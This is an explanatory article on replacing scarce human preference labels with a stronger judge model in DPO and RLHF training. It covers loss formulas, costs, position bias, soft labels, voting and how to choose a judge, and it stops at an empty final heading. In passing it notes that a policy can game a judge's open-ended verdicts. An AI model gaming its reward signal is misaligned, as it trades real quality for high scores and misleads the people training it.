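# Using a stronger judge model in place of scarce human preference data

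## Preference data and what a judge model replaces

Preference training is a late stage of training a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. One answer is marked as better, and training makes answers like it more likely. People made these comparisons in the first successful systems, but now a stronger language model, called a judge model or judge, often makes them.

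A small team might have a small language model to train (7 or 8 billion parameters), about 300 human comparisons of answer pairs, and paid access to a much stronger model. That is very little preference data to train on, so the team can either buy more comparisons or have the stronger model judge pairs of answers and train on its verdicts. Whether that swap is sensible depends a good deal on the role comparisons play in training.

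### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, with a preference label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. "Chosen" only means better than the other answer in the pair. Both answers may be wrong, or both may be good, and a model can still learn from the pair if the label is sound.

Developers collect comparisons, rather than human-written ideal answers for the model to copy, mostly because judging is easier than writing. Someone who could never write a good poem about a goldfish can usually say which of two goldfish poems is better. Lambert extends this point to language models in *Lecture 8*. Using a judge model depends on it, because the judge only has to recognise the better answer, not produce it.

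To steer training, the comparisons have to become numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a score r and ties the scores to the chance of winning a comparison:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. With a gap of 3 it would win about 95, and with no gap it would win 50. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73.

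Nobody knows the scores in advance, so the team trains a second model to produce them. This is the reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

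In the example, if the label favours A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the label favours B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores nearly three times as hard in the opposite direction. So when the reward model already scores a pair about right, a wrong label harms it more than a correct label helps. With a few hundred pairs, a handful of wrong labels can matter.

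In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained, known as the policy, then writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them in place of people, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training on the score alone could push the policy toward strange text that happens to score well, so most versions subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a setting called beta controlling its size.

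Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model. The trick is a piece of algebra. If the aim is to maximise reward minus the beta penalty, one can write down the best possible policy exactly: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer y and multiplies it by e^(r(y)/beta), then rescales so that everything adds up to 1. Turn that equation around and the reward becomes

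r(y) = beta × log(policy(y) / start(y)) + a constant

where the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy's own probabilities and no reward model:

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × D)

D = log(policy(chosen) / start(chosen)) − log(policy(rejected) / start(rejected))

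D measures how far the policy has shifted towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one since training began. The policy implies the earlier 73 per cent chance that the chosen answer wins when beta × D equals 1, so D has to reach 2 if beta is 0.5 and 10 if beta is 0.1. A high beta therefore keeps the policy close to where it started. DPO needs fewer components than RLHF and is the natural starting point for a team of this size.

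In both the reward-model loss and the DPO loss, the label only determines which answer goes in the "chosen" slot. A judge can therefore take over the labelling without any change to the prompts, answers or training code. This carries some risk, because training fits the judge's mistakes as readily as its correct labels. RLHF with labels from a judge is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The term also covers a shortcut in which the judge scores the policy's answers directly during training, with no stored pairs.

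### Why human labels are scarce

The obvious reason to use a judge model instead of human annotators is price. Lambert estimates in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that one piece of human preference data in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than one cent. At those prices, labeling 10,000 pairs would cost roughly $10,000 to $100,000 with people and under $100 with a judge.

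*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which compares the two kinds of data dollar for dollar, uses a similar estimate of $1.30 per human pair. The figure comes from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The paper's synthetic pairs cost about 1 cent each for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation, including generating the prompt and both answers and having the judge vote 32 separate times on every pair.

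| Source of the estimate | Human data | AI data |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert | $1 or more per label, sometimes above $10 per prompt | under $0.01 per label |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 per pair, annotators' pay only | $0.0102 (helpfulness) or $0.0194 (summarisation) per pair, answers included |

None of these figures is exact. The $1.30 leaves out recruiting, instructions and checking, and a specialist in law or medicine would presumably charge far more than a crowdworker. Lambert's example of a judge is GPT-4o, an old model, and a current top model that reasons at length before each verdict may well cost more than a cent. Still, the gap is around a hundredfold, so the estimates could be off by quite a lot and a judge model would still be much cheaper.

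Money may not be the main obstacle. Companies usually buy human preferences in bulk from data vendors, a process Lambert describes in *Preference Data*. A contract of about $500,000 is one of the smaller ones. The data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard much of the early batches while both sides work out what the instructions mean. Vendors have a limited supply of annotators and favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Buyers who want work on mathematics or code have to book it weeks ahead. The default terms often forbid the customer to release anything openly. Lambert adds that some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

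A team with 300 comparisons is not going to sign a contract like that. Its own staff probably made the 300 and lack the time to make many more. If a careful comparison takes three minutes, 300 take 15 hours, or about two days for one person, and 10,000 take 500 hours.

Preference pairs seem to work best when they are "on-policy", meaning that the answers come from the policy (the model in training) or a close relative of it. Models write differently and make different mistakes, so a label on another model's answers may concern a mistake that the policy never makes. This limits what a team can get from public human datasets, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, however good the labels are. Old pairs also fit the policy less well after a round of training, because its answers change. Meta collected data for Llama 2, an open model from 2023, in 14 stages. Each new round of human labels can take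 weeks, whereas a judge can label the new answers as soon as the policy has written them. The case for on-policy data is plausible, but Lambert concedes that the need for it "is not well documented", so a team should probably treat it as a strong convention and not as an established requirement.

### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Noise means errors in no consistent direction, as when one annotator is tired, another misreads the prompt, and a third likes bullet points. Over enough pairs, these errors mostly cancel. Bias means errors in the same direction, as when a judge tends to prefer the longer of two equally good answers. More labels from the same judge don't cancel this bias, and training on them reinforces it in the policy.

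Figures from Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the noise in preference labels. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 50 comparisons for each task. They agreed on 80 per cent for helpfulness and only 60 per cent for summaries, where coin-flipping would give about 50. The judge that labelled their training data voted 32 times on each pair, with the order of the answers shuffled. On average, about 92 per cent of its votes on helpfulness pairs and 88 per cent on summary pairs matched its own majority. The comparison is a bit unfair, since one model agrees with itself more easily than two people agree with each other, and 50 pairs is a small sample. It also measures only consistency, and repeated voting would not reveal a judge that is consistently wrong.

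The "low bias" half of the rule is also somewhat doubtful. People also reward length, tidy formatting and flattery, and Lambert lists all of these as biases that pass from human data into trained models. Human labels are low in bias mainly by comparison with judge labels. They do have one advantage if the team wants to know what its users prefer, because a user's label measures that preference directly, though unreliably, while a judge's label only predicts what the user's label would be.

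### Where AI labels came from

The practice goes back to Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in December 2022. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, the "constitution", and showed a language model a prompt, two answers and one of the principles. The model picked the answer that fitted the principle better. The paper also introduced the term RLAIF, which means training on a model's judgments in general. For a while people confused the two terms, but Constitutional AI is only one method of RLAIF.

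For the first version, Anthropic trained its reward model on AI labels for harmlessness but still used human labels for helpfulness, as Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*. The split makes sense because a short written principle can largely settle whether an answer encourages violence, but it is much harder to write down what makes one explanation of a tax form more useful than another.

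In 2023 researchers dropped the restriction. Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with an equal number of human labels on ordinary quality judgments. UltraFeedback, released the same year, was the first prominent preference dataset labeled entirely by AI. A pool of different models answered each prompt, a model rated the answers, and each training pair matched the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. This work became practical once models could judge reliably, which Lambert dates to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

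### How common the practice is now

AI labels have become common among teams that publish their methods. A well-documented example is *Olmo 3*, a family of fully open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025. A judge labelled some of the preference pairs for its chat version, and a simple rule produced the rest. In its reinforcement learning stage, *Olmo 3* (2025) uses programs to check mathematics, code and precise instructions. It uses a judge to score general chat from 0 to 1, because no program can check those answers. Chat made up about a fifth of the prompts in this stage for the reasoning version and 29 per cent for the chat version.

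Reward models now also learn from AI labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an open reward model, the developers gave many language models nearly the same written guidelines as their human annotators, and up to eight labelled examples for each new pair.

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes training a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages with no new human annotation. The last stage trains on a judge model's preferences. The team put it last to keep the policy's exposure to the judge as short as possible, because a judge's opinion of open-ended answers is easier to game than a unit test. They call this stage RLHF even though the preference signal comes from a judge, so "RLHF" in a recent report doesn't necessarily mean that humans did the labelling.

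Large commercial laboratories do not disclose the exact mix of human and judge-generated preference data behind the leading models. Lambert reports that many in the industry still regard human preference data as a substantial advantage over competitors. NVIDIA, which publishes more than most, uses both kinds. Open projects use judges partly because judges work and partly because the projects could not afford human labels, so their recipes do not show that human labels no longer matter.

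Lambert advises beginners to try AI feedback first and to expect to add human feedback as the work grows. That seems right for the team with 300 comparisons, but it leaves harder decisions open. The team still has to choose a judge model and work out what the policy will learn from it besides good judgment. It also has to recognize, before the money runs out, when human feedback may be a better way to spend it.

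## How a judge turns two answers into a preference label

Each preference label usually takes at least two calls to the judge model, one for each order of the two answers. The code is short, but small choices in it can change which answer is labeled "chosen".

### From two answers to a verdict

The team first has the policy answer the same prompt twice, using random sampling so that the answers differ. Banerjee and colleagues run their generator with two different random seeds. A team can also sample eight answers and compare only some of them, because extra answers are easy to generate.

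The answers then go into a judging prompt. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the 2023 comparison between AI and human labels, describes a layout that is still typical: instructions, a few optional worked examples, the user's text with two numbered answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=" for the judge to complete.

The judge's instructions can be one sentence or a page. Lee and colleagues only ask which summary is better in their short version, but define coherence, accuracy and coverage in the long one. Banerjee and colleagues also rank the criteria in their prompt for testing summaries. Even if a summary covers more, it should lose to one with neither fault if it contains leftover planning notes or runs longer than the original post.

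The prompt's wording also determines which answer is labeled "chosen". For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues asked the judge to pick the *more harmful* response, so they had to label the other one "chosen". A team that copied this prompt without reversing the labels would train its policy to prefer harmful responses.

The simplest way to read the verdict is to require a fixed output format. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), for example, requires the judge to output only a small JSON record whose "winner" field is 0 or 1. If the record also has a field for reasoning, that field should come first, because a language model generates text in order and an explanation written after the verdict can't affect it.

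Token probabilities give more information. A token is a word or piece of a word, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that, where the verdict is due, the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, with the other 0.10 spread over everything else. Lee and colleagues keep only the two verdict tokens and rescale them to add up to 1 (the softmax of their log-probabilities):

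P(1) = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80

The result is a soft label, which records how strongly the judge leans as well as which way.

### Swapping the order

Call the two answers A and B. If A came first, the judge has just given A 0.80. The team now puts B first and asks again. This time the judge gives "1" 0.45 and "2" 0.55, and since A is now number 2, A gets 0.55. The final label is the average:

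soft label for A = (0.80 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.675

A wins both times, but it scores 0.80 when it comes first and 0.55 when it comes second. This 25-point gap is position bias, and averaging the two scores largely cancels it because each answer appears once in the favoured slot. If A had scored only 0.30 when it came second, the average would be 0.55 and the two verdicts would contradict each other, because the judge would have picked whichever answer came first.

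Contradictions like this are common. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 16 judges the answers in both orders. The median judge changed its verdict on 9 per cent of general chat pairs and on 17 per cent of harder pairs with objectively correct answers. The rate rises when the answers are close. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, compared summaries of nearly equal length, and their four judges changed their verdicts on between 24 and 53 per cent of pairs.

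Stronger judges reduce the problem but do not remove it. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in at least 89 per cent of comparisons on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at least 80 per cent of comparisons on those criteria, but in only 72 to 76 per cent on significance and clarity.

A fixed correction for position bias won't work, because even a single judge can favour the first answer in one study and the second in another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), position affected the outcome for 329 summary pairs, and on 273 of them the same model chose whichever summary came second in both orders.

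Zarei and colleagues found that the layout of the prompt is one likely cause. In seven of their eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in both orders on 52 per cent of pairs when the article was above the summaries, but on only 7 per cent when the article was below them, where it favoured the second slot instead. So a correction measured on one prompt may be wrong for another.

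The team also can't save money by swapping the answer order only for pairs that look alike. Swapping every pair is safer, because the pairs whose verdicts flipped in this study were barely more similar in wording or structure than the others.

### Soft labels and ties

A soft label needs a slightly longer loss than a plain winner does. Here q is the soft label and m is the model's current margin in favour of A. In a reward model, m is r(A) − r(B), and in DPO it is beta × D with A as the chosen answer.

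loss = −q × log sigmoid(m) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(−m)

When q is 1, the second term vanishes and leaves the earlier loss. That loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always pushes the margin up. When q is 0.675, the loss is lowest at m = 0.73, where the model also gives A a 67.5 per cent chance of winning. If the margin goes above 0.73, training pushes it back down. This limits the effect of a doubtful pair, which is useful when some of the judge's doubtful verdicts are wrong.

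Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on soft labels. Many teams can't copy them exactly because most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study don't reveal token probabilities. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists two substitutes: averaging repeated yes-or-no verdicts, or asking the judge to state a number. With any of these methods, 0.675 describes how strongly the judge favors A, not a measured chance that people would pick A. Only human labels can show how much the two differ.

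When the judge gives contradictory verdicts on a pair, the team can keep the pair with a soft label near 0.5 or drop it. A label of 0.5 trains the model to rate the two answers equally, which is right if they are equally good and wrong if the judge missed a difference. Dropping the pair is simpler and probably the better default, since new answers are easy to generate, but pairs with obvious differences then make up a larger share of the data.

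Another option is to let the judge declare a tie. Zarei and colleagues found that adding an "Equal" option to a plain request for the better summary made a judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree more often in six of eight settings, partly because the judge sometimes chose "Equal" in one order and a winner in the other. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet adding the option raised its rate of disagreement from 53 to 70 per cent.

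The option worked much better when the judge compared one criterion at a time and first wrote an assessment of each summary. Adding the option and the written assessments to per-criterion judging cut disagreement by 44 to 65 per cent. However, only 9 to 29 per cent of comparisons produced the same winner in both orders, so a team would need roughly 3 to 11 comparisons for each usable label. The study used no human labels, so it didn't test whether verdicts that pick the same winner in both orders are more often right.

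### Instructions, reasoning and worked examples

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, as the judge. They tested their prompts by measuring the agreement rate, the share of answer pairs on which the judge picked the same answer as people had.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
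| Short, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so a gap of one point may be partly due to chance. Even so, small gains may be worth having. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from the prompt that scored 78.0 per cent and another on labels from the prompt that scored 76.1 per cent. Human raters preferred the first policy's summaries 59 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent after an adjustment for length. This result is suggestive at best because it comes from only one pair of policies.

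The judge first explained which answer was better, and its verdict probabilities were read only after that explanation had been added to the prompt. This step added more than a point on every task with the short instructions, but almost nothing on helpfulness or harmlessness with the detailed ones.

Many current models have a built-in reasoning mode, which seems to make them better judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found Qwen 3 judges more accurate with the mode on than off, even when the judges without it had better prompts. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that the benefit comes mainly in mathematics and code, where the judge has to check steps. On factual recall and short questions, judges usually reach the same verdict with or without reasoning, and sometimes reasoning makes the verdict worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

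Written reasoning can also make soft labels less accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) averaged over the probabilities of all verdicts instead of taking the most likely one. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, but judges that used it did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. A plausible explanation is that once the judge has written "answer 1 is better", the token "1" is almost certain and its probability no longer shows any doubt. A team might reasonably use written reasoning where answers need checking, and probabilities without written reasoning where the choice is mostly a matter of taste.

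Worked examples are the least predictable part of the prompt. Adding eight examples to the detailed instructions cut PaLM 2's agreement on summaries from 77.4 to 69.8 per cent. A poor choice of examples doesn't seem to explain the drop, since Lee and colleagues tried ten randomly chosen single examples with the short prompt, and the best only matched the result with no example. They suspect that the judge could already do the task and that the examples interfered. Examples helped on harmlessness, where people may draw the line in different places.

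This may not hold for newer judges, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* gave its judges up to eight examples. The team with 300 human comparisons can set some aside and measure how often the judge agrees with them, with and without examples, which is better than trusting a result from 2023.

If the judge's prompt includes worked examples, their verdicts need to be balanced. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) studied a judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt. The table shows how often the judge accepted answers on each of two datasets.

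| Verdicts in the examples | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Examples skewed towards acceptance made the judge far too lenient, while an equal skew towards rejection had almost no effect. This may be because the judge is already biased towards "yes", so examples of acceptance add to that bias, while examples of rejection must first offset it. The researchers did not record the probabilities needed to test this explanation.

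The evidence is also narrow, coming from one 8-billion-parameter judge with a single set of examples for each skew, and the lenient set also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues did not test judges that compare two answers. For those judges, the closest equivalent would be a set of examples in which answer 1 always wins. Alternating the winner takes no extra work, and Lee and colleagues did so in their harmlessness prompt, where the verdict was "2" in one example and "1" in the other.

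### Voting, and why a stable verdict can be wrong

A judge that samples its output randomly may give different verdicts on the same pair. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations per pair and combined the resulting verdicts, the labels got worse. Agreement on summaries fell from 78.0 per cent with a single unsampled explanation to 76.2 per cent with 16 mildly random ones and 72.8 per cent with the most random ones. They suggest that random sampling produced poorer explanations.

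In *Rating Roulette* (2025), by contrast, the majority verdict of three runs agreed with human labels more often than a single run did on average. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, it also beat the best single run. Turning sampling off, which had worked best for PaLM 2, lowered accuracy. The results may differ because reasoning models handle random sampling better, but neither study tests this.

Banerjee and colleagues' 2026 pipeline relies heavily on voting. Its 32 votes on helpfulness pairs are 92 per cent self-consistent, but this does not mean they are 92 per cent accurate.

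Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments of the same pair makes the judge's usual verdict more likely to become the label, whether or not that verdict is correct. If the judge picks the better answer 65 per cent of the time on some pair, a majority of 3 votes is right 72 per cent of the time, and a majority of 11 is right 85 per cent of the time. If the judge is misled on another pair, perhaps by confident but false claims, and picks the better answer only 35 per cent of the time, a majority of 3 is right 28 per cent of the time and a majority of 11 only 15 per cent.

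Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable but also had the worst position bias. It scored 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdict when asked again, partly because it kept favouring the answer in the same position. It chose that position about 69 per cent of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose it 50 per cent of the time.

The order of the answers across votes also matters. This pipeline shuffles the order separately for each vote, so if the judge always picks the first answer for a given pair, the 32 votes amount to 32 coin flips. These end in an exact tie only 14 per cent of the time, and in the other 86 per cent the shuffle decides the winner. Using each order exactly 16 times would always produce a tie, and the team could drop the pair. Banerjee and colleagues discarded only 754 tied pairs out of 105,882, so some pairs decided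 by the shuffle may remain, although the high average consistency suggests that they are uncommon. Requiring at least 24 of the 32 votes to agree would also remove nearly all of them.

For a small team, a sensible start is to call the judge twice per pair, once with the answers in each order. Extra votes are most useful on pairs where those two calls disagree or the result is close. For the other pairs, the money may be better spent on new prompts.

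### Comparisons, scores and rubric items

A judge doesn't have to compare answers directly. It can score each answer alone, say from 1 to 10, and the team can pair a high scorer with a low scorer. It can also check each answer against a rubric, a list of separate items such as "cites no invented facts", and add up the results. The number of calls differs a good deal:

| Form of judgment | Calls for 2 answers | Calls for 8 answers | Main weakness |
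|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, both orders | 2 | 56 for every pair | position bias |
| One score per answer | 2 | 8 | ties and vague scales |
| Four rubric items, asked separately | 8 | 32 | unstable items, arbitrary weights |

When there are many answers, scoring each one takes less compute than comparing every pair, but judges tend to give the same few scores. Token probabilities help here as well, because averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can break ties. Suppose the judge's most likely score for each of two answers is 7, with a probability of 0.6. For the first answer, the remaining probability is 0.3 on 8 and 0.1 on 9, so the average is 7.5. For the second, it is 0.3 on 6 and 0.1 on 5, so the average is 6.5. Lee and colleagues compute scores this way when they use the judge directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

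A more basic problem with scores is that the judge has nothing to compare the answer with. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used judges to estimate models' capabilities from records of problems the models had solved. Pairwise judging cut the prediction error by a factor of 5.3 compared with a simple baseline, while scoring one record at a time did not significantly beat the baseline. Estimating ability is a different task from labelling preferences, so this result supports comparisons only indirectly.

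*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a position bias that also occurs in rubric-based scoring, where the order of the score options or criteria in the prompt can affect the result. Its remedy is to rotate the list so that every option appears equally often in each position, which again multiplies the number of judge calls.

Rubric items make a verdict easier to inspect, because the team can see which item decided it. But the most important items tend to be the hardest to judge. Zarei and colleagues had judges compare summaries one criterion at a time, with written assessments and an "Equal" option. Reversing the order of the summaries typically changed the verdict on 4 per cent of pairs for fluency and 43 per cent for informativeness. Someone also has to decide how much each item counts. Yes-or-no items may be especially prone to the leniency that Ahmad and colleagues found.

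Pairwise comparison seems to rarely produce circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Zarei and colleagues found circles in at most 1.7 per cent of the sets of three summaries where the judge named a consistent winner for every pair.

With two answers per prompt, comparing them in both orders takes two judge calls, the same as scoring each one, and directly produces the preference label used in DPO. With eight answers, the team can score them all, pick one from near the top and one from near the bottom, and compare only those two in both orders. This takes 10 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders would take 56.

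## Choosing the judge model

The model at the top of a leaderboard may still be the wrong judge for a particular task, so a team needs to test candidates on its own data. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Shortlist three or four models that the team can afford and may legally use.
2. Label a gold set, a small set of answer pairs from the team's own task with human preference labels.
3. Measure how often each judge agrees with those labels, and how often two people agree with each other.
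4. Test each judge for biases that would matter in this task.
5. Train the policy briefly on labels from the best two judges and have people compare the results.

Each candidate judge is a model together with a prompt. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how often judges picked a correct answer over an incorrect one in mathematics, code and other checkable tasks. Claude 3.5 was right 68 per cent of the time with one judging prompt and 59 per cent with another. With the better prompt, the much smaller GPT-4o-mini was right 63 per cent of the time, so the prompt mattered more than the model in this comparison. The team should therefore test each judge with the prompt it will use for labelling.

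### General models, reward models and fine-tuned judges

The obvious candidate is a general chat model with a judging prompt. Its main advantage is that the team can edit the prompt and relabel the data if it decides, for example, that answers should be shorter or cite a source.

A ready-made reward model labels quickly, and it has no position bias because it scores each answer alone. However, its scores reflect the preference data its developers used, and the team can't change its criteria with instructions.

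Small reward models can be surprisingly good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 of them, along with general models used as judges. Most of the 1,865 test prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25 per cent on those.

| Judge | Average | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 98.4 |
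| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 86.2 |

The 8-billion-parameter reward model has the best average score, but Gemini is 12 points ahead in mathematics, so a team training a mathematics tutor would choose badly if it looked only at the average. Both general-purpose models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably do better.

A fine-tuned judge is a language model with extra training in judging, and it still takes a prompt and can explain its verdict. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built one called RISE-Judge from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They had GPT-4o judge pairs whose better answer was already known, showing each pair in both orders, and trained the new judge on the explanations that led to the right verdict both times. For the pairs GPT-4o failed, they sampled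 several judgments from the new judge and used DPO to train it to favour the correct ones. RISE-Judge scored 92.7 per cent on the original RewardBench, against 86.7 for GPT-4o.

The RISE-Judge paper also tested whether its judge's labels trained a better policy. Each judge labelled answers from an in-house model, which then trained on those labels with DPO. On AlignBench, a Chinese chat benchmark, the model's score rose from 7.20 to 7.40 with GPT-4o's labels and to 7.60 with RISE-Judge's. GPT-4o did the scoring, so any favouritism towards a policy trained on its own labels should have worked against RISE-Judge. But the paper gives only one result per judge and no human ratings, and a gap of 0.2 could be luck. The result makes specialised judges worth shortlisting, but it doesn't show that they beat today's best general models, which are far ahead of GPT-4o.

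A team with 300 comparisons can't realistically build its own RISE-Judge, which took about 40,000 training examples. It would have to download an existing one, and fine-tuned judges can become less accurate on answers from newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, 2026) trained judges on mathematics answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of model and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

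Part of that fall could be because stronger models' answers are harder to judge. Retraining gives better evidence. On the same new answers, judges trained on recent answers beat judges trained on old ones by 0.3 to 7.6 points. They also did fairly well on older models' answers, where the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. So the newest version of a fine-tuned judge is probably the safer choice, even for a small policy that writes weak answers.

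Questions that the judge had not seen in training were a bigger problem, lowering its accuracy by up to 10.2 points even though they came from the same collection as the training questions. Nearly all of a team's prompts will be new to a downloaded judge, so its published accuracy may overstate its accuracy on them.

### Does a stronger model judge better?

In early evidence, larger judge models clearly agreed with people more often. Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of PaLM 2 as judges of summaries. The smallest agreed with people on 62.7 per cent of pairs, the middle one on 73.8 per cent and the largest on 78.0 per cent.

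The ranking is less clear-cut among current models. For *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) needed a judge for long research reports, so they had experts mark 402 rubric items as pass or fail across 20 reports. They then tested four models in 11 configurations. The table gives average accuracy over three runs. Where they tried both with and without random sampling, it gives the results without.

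| Judge | No reasoning | Low reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 84.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6% | not tested | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.6% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | not tested | 79.4% |

With high reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored below both lightweight "Flash" models. Turning reasoning on added 3 to 7 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well with a little reasoning as with a lot. Using less can save money, since long reasoning can make up most of the price of a verdict.

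With 402 items, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, and probably more because items from the same report are likely to share difficulties. The 2-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek therefore means little, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of about 5 points over GPT-5.5 is more credible. The experts marked single rubric items, and a model that does this well may not be as good at choosing between two answers.

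The best judge also depends on the type of mistake. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), researchers planted one error in a research agent's work and asked judges to score the original and damaged versions separately. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher.

| Judge | Reasoning errors | Tool-use errors | Report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (open weights) | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
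| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |

Equal scores count as failures, so a result below 50 per cent often means that the judge gave both versions the same mark, and doesn't show that it was worse than a coin flip. The ranking of the models is more informative. An open model that a team can run itself found the most reasoning errors but did much worse than the three proprietary models in the table at detecting misused tools.

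Even a large difference in agreement may have little effect on the trained policy. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from the smallest PaLM 2 and another on labels from the largest. People preferred the first to the untrained baseline 68 per cent of the time and the second 71 per cent, a gap that was not statistically significant. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the second policy would therefore beat the first only about 54 per cent of the time. Yet in their comparison of prompts, the two policies differed at least as much, even though agreement differed by only 2 points.

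The small judge probably succeeded because many of its errors were noise rather than bias. Whatever the reason, agreement seems to be only a loose guide to the policy a judge will produce. It is useful for rejecting bad judges but much less useful for ranking decent ones.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Public benchmarks have a similar weakness. Frick and colleagues trained several policies, each with a different reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models. Among the strongest reward models, those that scored higher on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. One possible cause is that benchmark builders often make bad answers by damaging good ones or changing the prompt, while a policy in training makes different mistakes.

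*RewardBench 2* uses new prompts and harder choices, partly to fix this. Malik and colleagues report that its scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores are helpful but less dependable for reinforcement learning, where training with the top-scoring reward model can produce a poor policy, particularly if the two come from different model families.

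Benchmarks also don't cover some tasks. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, needed a judge that could tell whether an answer was gentle, casual or persuasive. They ran their own comparison because existing judge benchmarks mostly cover general helpfulness and safety. Scores from the closest benchmark category can help a team shortlist judges, but they can't replace a gold set.

### Terms, privacy and version changes

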